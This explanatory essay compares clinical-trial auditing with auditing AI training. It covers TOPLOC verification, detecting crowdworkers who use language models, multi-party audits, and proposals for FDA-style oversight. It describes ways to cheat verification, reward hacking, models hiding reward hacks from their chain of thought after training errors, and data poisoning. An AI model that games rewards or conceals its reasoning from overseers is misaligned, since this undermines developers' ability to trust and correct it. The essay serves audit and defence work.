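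A contributor could save money by running a smaller model and submitting its output as the required model's. To prevent this, the contributor's software uses the TOPLOC method to make a compact fingerprint of the activations in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens. A trusted checker runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the activations with the fingerprints. A model has to write text one token at a time but can process finished text all at once, so checking the text can be up to 100 times faster than writing it. The check also tolerates the small rounding differences between processors.

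According to *TOPLOC* (2025), the fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes for a 10,000-token answer. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

Jaghouar and colleagues added further checks for other ways to cheat.

| Shortcut | Check |
|---|---|
| Writing with a small model and using the right one only for the fingerprint | The right model's probabilities for the chosen tokens should not form a second cluster near zero |
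| Cutting answers short | An answer must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that the model gave a probability above 10% |
| Choosing easy tasks | A formula assigns tasks from the contributor's address, the step number and the number of earlier submissions |
| Reporting impossible scores | Scores must fall within set limits |

Making the fingerprints slowed contributors by only about 1%. The checkers tested random samples of the submissions, usually within a minute, and the system penalised and expelled contributors whose files failed.

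Honest differences are much easier to separate from faults here than in a clinical trial, because every contributor is supposed to run the same calculation. Hospitals have different patients, but two computers with the same model and text should get nearly the same activations. The stop-token rule is less reliable because an honest answer could fail it. A model that gives the stop token a probability of 8% will sometimes choose it.

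Some dishonest answers could also pass. A contributor could report full marks for a wrong answer and still satisfy the limits on scores, so the coordinator should rerun the grader on at least a sample. A contributor could also generate many answers to each task with the right model and submit only those with a trait it wanted to promote. The extra computation would deter someone trying to save money, but might not deter a saboteur.

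*Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies attacks on this kind of shared training and reports defences that stopped up to 100% of them. The exception was an attack that slowed the training with very long answers. Without a cap on length, the defences could not distinguish these from honest long answers.

INTELLECT-2 had no privacy barrier because its tasks, code and final model are public. A company with secret tasks could still make the same kind of fingerprints when its own data centres generate attempts. A checker running in trusted hardware could later use them to confirm that the recorded attempts came from the declared checkpoint, which replaying the weight updates alone cannot establish.

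### Annotators who let a model do the work

Human data suppliers are the closest match to the sites of a trial. A developer can give the same question to several annotators, compare all their answers and ask any annotators who seem suspicious to explain theirs.

Crowdworkers fabricate work often enough to matter. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat at a summarising task. A developer buying preference data may therefore pay for human judgment and receive another model's preferences, including any biases.

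The simplest checks use time and agreement. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), researchers collecting judgments about how long events last accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and required at least five seconds per task. They collected five answers to each task and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance).

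If annotators disagree on 16% of comparisons when chance would produce 50%, α is 0.68. The researchers also reached a final average of 0.68 after repeatedly removing the worker whose answers seemed least reliable and recalculating α. Values of 0.6 or more count as substantial agreement.

Removing annotators who disagree usually raises α, whether they were careless or held a minority view. That may be acceptable for a question with a fairly clear answer, but for preference data it could remove the annotators who dislike flattery. The time limit catches people who click through quickly, but a program can easily evade it by waiting five seconds.

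Developers can also mix in test items with known answers, often called golden questions. Suppose careful annotators get 95% of these right and people who click at random get 50%. Removing anyone who gets fewer than 16 out of 20 right will exclude about 0.3% of the careful annotators and 99.4% of the random clickers. But an annotator who copies a good language model's answers will probably pass.

Golden questions are also hard to write for preferences. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that there is often no correct answer, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that real differences in taste make it hard to tell whether an annotator is trying. A golden question with an obvious answer avoids this problem, but it is a poor measure of how carefully the annotator handles close cases.

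Zhang and colleagues' method looks for human information that a language model would not supply. The developer first has a model answer the questions, then groups together those on which the model gave the same answer. Within a group, an annotator's score is

(agreement with others on the same question) − (agreement with others on different questions).

Suppose the model chose answer A in every one of a group of comparisons, while people generally prefer A in 70% of them and B in the rest. If each honest annotator follows the general preference 90% of the time, two of them will agree 82% of the time on the same comparison and 55% of the time on different ones. Their score is the difference, 0.27. Two annotators who copy the model will always agree on both, so they score zero, although a simple agreement rate would rank them above the honest pair.

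The researchers tested the method on real datasets in which they had replaced some annotators with simulated cheats. These cheats copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On preference data, the method scored a randomly chosen honest annotator above a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for the other methods. The other methods did worse than chance with some mixes of cheats.

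The method may perform worse today than these results suggest. The developer and the cheats used the same model, and the method works less well when they use different ones. The study also used models that are now old, and a newer model may imitate human preferences more closely. Even in the test, some of the original annotators scored lower than the average cheat. They may also have been cheating, or may have had harder questions. As with a clinical site, a low score is a reason to investigate but not to dismiss anyone.

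Annotators who work honestly can also produce labels that look machine-made. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 judgments, some after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions made annotators more confident and moved their answers towards the model's, but did not make them faster. When the researchers used those answers to evaluate the model, its score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a supplier's software displays such suggestions, all of its annotators' answers may move towards the model's without anyone cheating.

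### Comparing whole suppliers

Zhang and colleagues compare individual annotators, but a developer usually contracts with companies and may have only three or four suppliers, too few to identify an outlier reliably. If each supplier also works on different questions, the developer can't tell a biased supplier from one whose questions are unusual.

The developer can fix the second problem by sending some questions to every supplier and to a small group of its own annotators. Suppose a supplier's annotators choose the more flattering answer in 60% of 1,000 shared comparisons, while the developer's own group does so in 50%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large if the answers were independent. The cause could still be harmless, such as different norms of politeness in another country, so the developer would need to ask about recruitment and instructions. An outside auditor could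 receive these totals without seeing any of the comparisons.

Written answers from experts offer more to examine than a choice between A and B, because software can look for signs of machine-written style. Zhang and colleagues also outline a version of their method for longer texts, such as peer reviews. A language model converts each text into a list of 19 numbers, which the method then compares.

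Training environments are easier to test than people, because the developer can run them as often as it likes. It could submit a known cheat to each programming environment, such as code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, and list the graders that reward it. These cheats would work like golden questions for suppliers. The graders in INTELLECT-2 gave no credit for passing only some of a program's tests, to discourage solutions that memorised the public tests.

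### Auditing a model when every party keeps its data

Suppose several banks jointly train a model to assess loan applications, and a rejected customer wants to know whether one bank's data caused the decision. No bank will show its records to the others, and an auditor must be sure that the data each bank supplies for the audit is the same data it used for training.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called Arc for monitoring shared training. It relies on secure multi-party computation, in which each party splits its data into random-looking shares and gives them to different computers. If a bank splits the figure 40 into 95 and −55, neither computer can recover the 40 from its share. Each computer can add its share to one from another bank, and combining the two sums reveals only the banks' total. Arc assumes that at least one of the computers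 is honest.

Each bank commits to its data before training, and the computers check that the data it supplies match the commitment. After training, the banks and the computers sign a receipt that links the data to the resulting model. When a customer receives a decision, Arc extends the receipt to cover the application and the decision. The customer can later present the receipt and request an audit from a list of permitted ones. The banks then enter their data again in secret, and the computers check the data against the receipt before they run the audit. Arc identifies any bank that enters different data or tries to abort the audit.

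Checking large datasets in secret is slow with ordinary hashes, so Arc uses algebra. It treats the data *x*_1, …, *x*_d as the coefficients of a polynomial,

*g*(β) = *x*_1β + *x*_2β² + … + *x*_dβ^d,

and evaluates it at a point β, chosen at random after the bank has made its commitment. If the data are 3, 5 and 2, and β is 10, the result is 2,530. If the bank changes the 5 to a 4, the result is 2,430, which no longer matches the commitment. Arc adds a random number to hide the result, and it draws β from such an enormous range that altered data would almost certainly fail. The researchers found the method up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested, with records up to a million times smaller.

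One of the permitted audits estimates how much each party contributed to a suspicious answer. It partly removes one party's influence from the model through further training, then measures whether the answer becomes less likely. This reveals less than an audit that identifies individual records. *UTrace* (2024) also aims to trace poisoning in a privately trained model back to the participant responsible. Such methods could let a federation identify a bad participant after something has gone wrong, which secure aggregation otherwise prevents.

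Like a successful replay, Arc's check can't show whether the data were true. Honest parties could also fail an audit. For example, if a hospital has since deleted some records at a patient's request, its data will no longer match the receipt. Multi-party computation becomes very slow as the number of parties grows. Arc can instead work with a model trained on unencrypted data, but whoever runs the training then sees the data and has to prove that it trained the model correctly.

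Some private audits do not link the auditor's evidence to the original data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reviews a scheme in which a company turns part of its training data into artificial records, then gives an auditor those records and the model's predictions to check whether the model treats groups fairly. Nothing proves that the predictions came from the model, so the company can change them.

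Another option is to have a language model read each party's data. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) places the model inside trusted hardware, where it inspects private files and answers a limited number of true-or-false questions from an outsider. The experiments tested whether computer code had properties that its authors had described in publications. In a federation, a coordinator could ask the same question about every participant's data, such as whether it includes detailed answers to requests for weapons instructions. If the answer was "true" for only one participant, the coordinator could investigate that participant's data further.

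Limiting the questions protects privacy, since 20 true-or-false answers can reveal at most 20 bits of information about the data. But it also makes it harder to notice a fault nobody thought to ask about. The model can also make mistakes, so the coordinator should first test it on files with known faults, including some that contain jailbreaks.

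## Which trial methods carry over to model training, and where does the comparison fail?

Trial methods carry over best to training in which one company or coordinator receives work from many similar units, and worst to comparisons between rival AI companies. The table shows how far four kinds of AI training meet the seven conditions that make these methods work in trials.

| Condition | Rival AI companies | Suppliers to one company | Environments and runs in one company | Institutions training jointly |
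|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many comparable units | No, only a handful | Many annotators, often few firms | Hundreds of environments, few large runs | Often 10 to 100, with differing data |
| Protocol fixed in advance | Each writes its own | Yes, in contracts and instructions | Only if the developer declares one | Yes, shared software needs one |
| Enough data per unit | Yes | Usually | Usually | Less so at small institutions |
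| Mostly sound units | Unknown | Likely, unless they share a bad tool | Not if they share faulty code | Usually an assumption |
| Source record | Yes, but each company writes its own | Yes, if the contract requires one | Yes, but the developer writes it | Yes, but it stays with the institution |
| Checker with no stake | Only an outsider | The developer, for most faults | Only an outsider | The coordinator, in part |
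| Legal right to inspect | Hardly any | By contract | By invitation | By agreement |

### A handful of companies, hundreds of environments

If an auditor compares five equally sound AI companies on reward hacking, each has a one-in-five chance of having the worst figures, so coming last is weak evidence of a problem. With so few companies, a bad one also distorts the standard it is compared against. By the formula for the limit of central monitoring, √((1 − *w*)/*w*), one bad company among five can reach a *z* of only about 2, however bad it is, while one bad environment among 200 could reach 14. The companies also train on different data and may count reward hacks differently, so even a large gap would be hard to interpret.

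Comparison within a company is much more promising. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview that gave the reward function access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. According to a passage that a reader quotes below the article, it was confined to three kinds of environment: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems.

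Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, the groups were much like trial sites, and one person applying the same test to every environment could have found the faulty ones. When 8% of reward inputs contain the model's reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them, but the person reading the sample has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. Those episodes came mostly near the end of training, so Redwood suggests focusing some checks on stages that may have an unusual influence on the model.

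Unlike trial sites, training environments all affect the same subject, the model. A habit the model learns in office tasks can spread to its programming, whereas a fault at one hospital does not change the patients at another. By the end of a run, there may be no unaffected behaviour left for comparison. As well as the model's behaviour, an auditor should therefore compare the graders and the information each grader receives, because these stay separate throughout the run.

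A protocol is also harder to fix in advance for a training run than for a trial, since developers often have good reasons to change a run partway through. But they can still state beforehand who may change a reward, what evidence a change requires and how staff must log it. An auditor could then recognise a deviation from the protocol.

The source record is a bigger problem. In a clinical trial, an auditor can check the reported data against the hospital's own charts, but a developer writes all the records of its own training runs. Commitments stop the developer from rewriting those records later, but they don't prevent false entries at the start. For purchased data, the developer can create a separate record by requiring suppliers to keep their annotators' original answers and show them to an auditor on request.

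Hospitals that train a model together already keep separate source data. For them, the main obstacles are differences between patients and secure aggregation.

### Who checks the sponsor?

The comparison with trials is weakest on who checks whom. A trial sponsor has commercial reasons to catch a bad site, and an AI developer has similar reasons to catch a supplier that sells it fake annotations. The developer can run the statistical methods itself and will probably want to run them well.

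The developer has less interest in finding a fault that is its own or that makes the product more popular. If annotators favour flattery and customers enjoy the result, the developer may see little reason to look for the bias. Staff who discover a faulty reward a week before release may have to postpone the launch. An outside auditor can therefore let the developer compare its suppliers, then check that it included all of them and followed up the alarms. But the auditor can't rely on the developer to determine whether it left a file off its own list.

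Some of this work could fall to an internal audit department, which reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, write that in-house auditors create less risk of leaks but raise more doubts about independence than outside firms. They favour a hybrid, in which an internal head of audit works with outside specialists. Internal audit could improve the records that an outsider later relies on, but it would not replace the outsider, because the board also has an interest in releasing the model.

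Outsiders can lose their independence too. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that embedded auditors who have a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, which would be harder to get if they were kept out of the building.

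One answer is to rotate the assessors and have a second team that never works on site recheck some of their findings. That takes more people than the field now has. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) puts the number of US government bank examiners at more than 60,000, whereas METR has six people at Anthropic.

### Should AI have its own FDA?

Drug regulation offers model training more than statistical methods. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called in October for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) give a reason that applies directly to training. Nobody can tell from a finished pill alone whether it is safe and effective, so regulators oversee how companies develop and make it. Attacks on a model's training data can likewise be imperceptible in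 the finished model. They also admire the FDA for inspecting regularly and publishing the results. They propose a board that keeps audit standards up to date, because they fear that fixed rules would soon be obsolete and that industry could capture whoever writes them.

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, emphasises how many independent parties are involved in a trial. Ethics committees, safety boards, contract research firms and the doctors who treat the patients have their own duties, and many can lose a licence or face prosecution for neglecting them. Most of these roles have no standard equivalent in AI. The essay also estimates that safety and quality take 50–90% of drug development budgets but only a few per cent of AI companies' spending. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the drug figure includes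 the cost of trials and failed candidates, which also covered testing whether the drugs worked.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, regards the FDA as a source of lessons rather than a model to copy. The most relevant lesson for auditors in its *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* is that the agency made companies produce evidence about their drugs in an industry that had been largely opaque. *Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and recommends that governments seriously consider requiring approval for frontier models.

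Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's system would fit AI without major changes. A molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, but anyone with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it into something different. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can see when a company starts a trial. An AI regulator might see only some of a developer's tests, or never learn that a model exists. Carpenter and Ezell say these obstacles might shrink as testing and the industry change.

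Some of the obstacles matter less for an audit of training. The auditor can treat a training run with committed records as the unit of audit, and any later fine-tuning as a new run with its own record. The auditor can check whether those records are true without listing everything that could go wrong, but needs some idea of what counts as harm to judge whether the rewards are good. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, complain that much safety research still assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

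Another objection is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the economy, and that large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand long waits while start-ups can't. This is a serious argument against making developers wait for permission, but an audit done during training need not delay a release. The audit would still cost money, which is a good reason to require it only of the largest developers.

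The methods may not work without the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test carefully because the regulator can keep the drug off the market, and because they will need its approval again for their next drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). Some of those studies may have needed more time, but the figure suggests that companies are less likely to keep their promises once the product is on sale. Auditors who rely on an AI company's voluntary cooperation have similarly weak leverage from the start.

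The United States is unlikely to adopt an approval system soon. In July, PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported that the administration would not require formal licensing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, industry and the administration could instead agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

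FINRA can demand records from its members and fine or expel them, but it doesn't approve every product they sell. A similar body for AI could give auditors the legal right to inspect, which they now lack. For checking training, that right matters more than a formal approval stage, provided that refusing an inspection has serious consequences.

Drug trials offer less guidance on deliberate misuse. As the physician points out in the essay, trials test whether a drug harms the people who take it and were never meant to stop someone from using it as a weapon.

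### Eight visits for forty suppliers

Suppose that a developer buys training data from 40 suppliers, that two of them are at fault, and that an auditor can visit eight. If the auditor chooses at random, the chance of reaching at least one faulty supplier is

1 − (32 × 31)/(40 × 39) = 36%.

Suppose the auditor ranks the suppliers with a risk score, and each faulty supplier has a 70% chance of being among the eight with the worst scores. If the two chances are independent, the auditor reaches at least one faulty supplier 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the time. The 70% is optimistic, since TEMPER's triggers did little better than chance.

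The suppliers may also learn what the score measures. If the faulty ones then look like everyone else, the score is no better than chance and the 91% falls back to about 36%. If they are so careful about the indicators that they look better than everyone else, the auditor will never visit them.

Random visits protect against that. The table assumes that each faulty supplier has a 70% chance of being selected by the score, which falls to 60% when the auditor uses the score to choose six visits and to 50% when the auditor uses it to choose four. The auditor draws the random visits from the suppliers the score did not select.

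| Visits by score | Random visits | Score works | Faulty suppliers look ordinary | Faulty suppliers look best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 91% | 36% | 0% |
| 6 | 2 | 86% | 36% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 36% | 21% |
| 0 | 8 | 36% | 36% | 36% |

When the score works, choosing half of the visits at random instead of by score lowers the chance of reaching a faulty supplier by 11 percentage points. When the faulty suppliers look best, the four random visits have a 21% chance of reaching one of them. Over four rounds with a fresh draw each time, that chance rises to 62%, while an auditor who relied on the score alone would still have no chance.

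The random visits also test the score. If the auditor keeps finding faults on random visits to suppliers with good scores, the auditor should change the indicators. An even split between random and scored visits seems sensible while the score is new, and the auditor can shift towards scored visits if the score proves reliable.

These figures hold only if a visit always reveals the fault. If the auditor recognises it only 80% of the time, the 91% drops to 81%. A visit should therefore include checks that the supplier cannot prepare for, such as asking annotators to explain randomly chosen answers.

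### What each further check would catch

Visits to suppliers can't reveal what the developer did with the data afterwards. A fuller audit would start before training, when the developer would declare its procedure and commit to its data and reward code. During the run, the developer would commit to logs and checkpoints. A program that the auditor has checked would compare suppliers and environments, and a neutral inspector or trusted hardware would replay random steps. The auditor would also test the graders directly, and later examine the finished model alongside earlier checkpoints.

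| Fault | Check most likely to catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's annotators copy a language model | Comparison of annotators, then a visit | Replay |
| Every supplier's annotators favour flattery | Tests of the model, or a separate group of annotators | Comparison between suppliers |
| The developer trains on an undeclared file | Replay of random steps | Visits to declared suppliers |
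| One environment's grader rewards cheating | Submitting known cheats to every grader | Replay |
| An outsider hides a few harmful documents in the declared data | A scan of the whole dataset, if the documents look unusual | Replay and small random samples |
| The starting model already has a hidden behaviour | Examination of the starting model, or its own verified record | Replay of the later training |

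The checks' success rates can be combined only for faults that more than one check can detect. Three independent checks that each have a 70% chance of catching a fault would together catch it 97% of the time, but the chance stays at 70% if only one of them can detect that kind of fault. An auditor should therefore ask which faults no check covers before adding more of any one check. The most worrying gap in this programme is that it could miss a small number of harmful documents that look ordinary, because examining the finished model might not reveal their effect either.

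Speed is another constraint. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, while TEMPER's visits took about three years. The comparisons and replays can run automatically during training, but the visits would have to continue from one model to the next.

### The programme and Google's misplaced penalty

Replay and supplier visits would both have missed the error in Google's training run. Comparing environments would also have missed it if the penalty applied in all of them.

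The first warning would probably have come from comparing checkpoints. Suppose the developer had declared that it would investigate if the model's talk of hacking fell by more than 20% from the start of the run. It fell by 61% overall, so a steady decline would have crossed that limit about a third of the way through. Crossing the limit would not have shown that anything was wrong, since a model that had stopped cheating would also talk about it less. But the comparable run showed no such fall, which would have given the auditor a reason to look at the reward.

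Redwood Research also proposes testing the reward code directly, which could have found the cause by changing only the chain of thought in random rollouts. To detect a penalty on shortcuts, the auditor should add a sentence that admits to taking a shortcut, because replacing one harmless sentence with another might leave the score the same. One such test could reveal a penalty that affected every rollout, but if the penalty affected only 8% of them, as in Anthropic's case, it would take 36 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. Language models used as graders can give the same text different scores, so the auditor would need to repeat each test to rule out chance.

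An auditor could then have measured the damage by finding reward hacks in the model's solutions and counting how many were missing from its reasoning. For a rise in that share from 11.2% to 36.4%, comparing about 45 hacks from an early checkpoint with 45 from the last would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An auditor with only the last checkpoint could find the unmentioned hacks but could not tell that they had become more common.

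None of this requires reading the training data in bulk, but it does require the reward code, some rollouts and an early checkpoint, which a developer can make available on its own machines. The reward code is among the concentrated secrets developers guard most closely, so an auditor without a right to inspect it might receive everything else and still miss the error.
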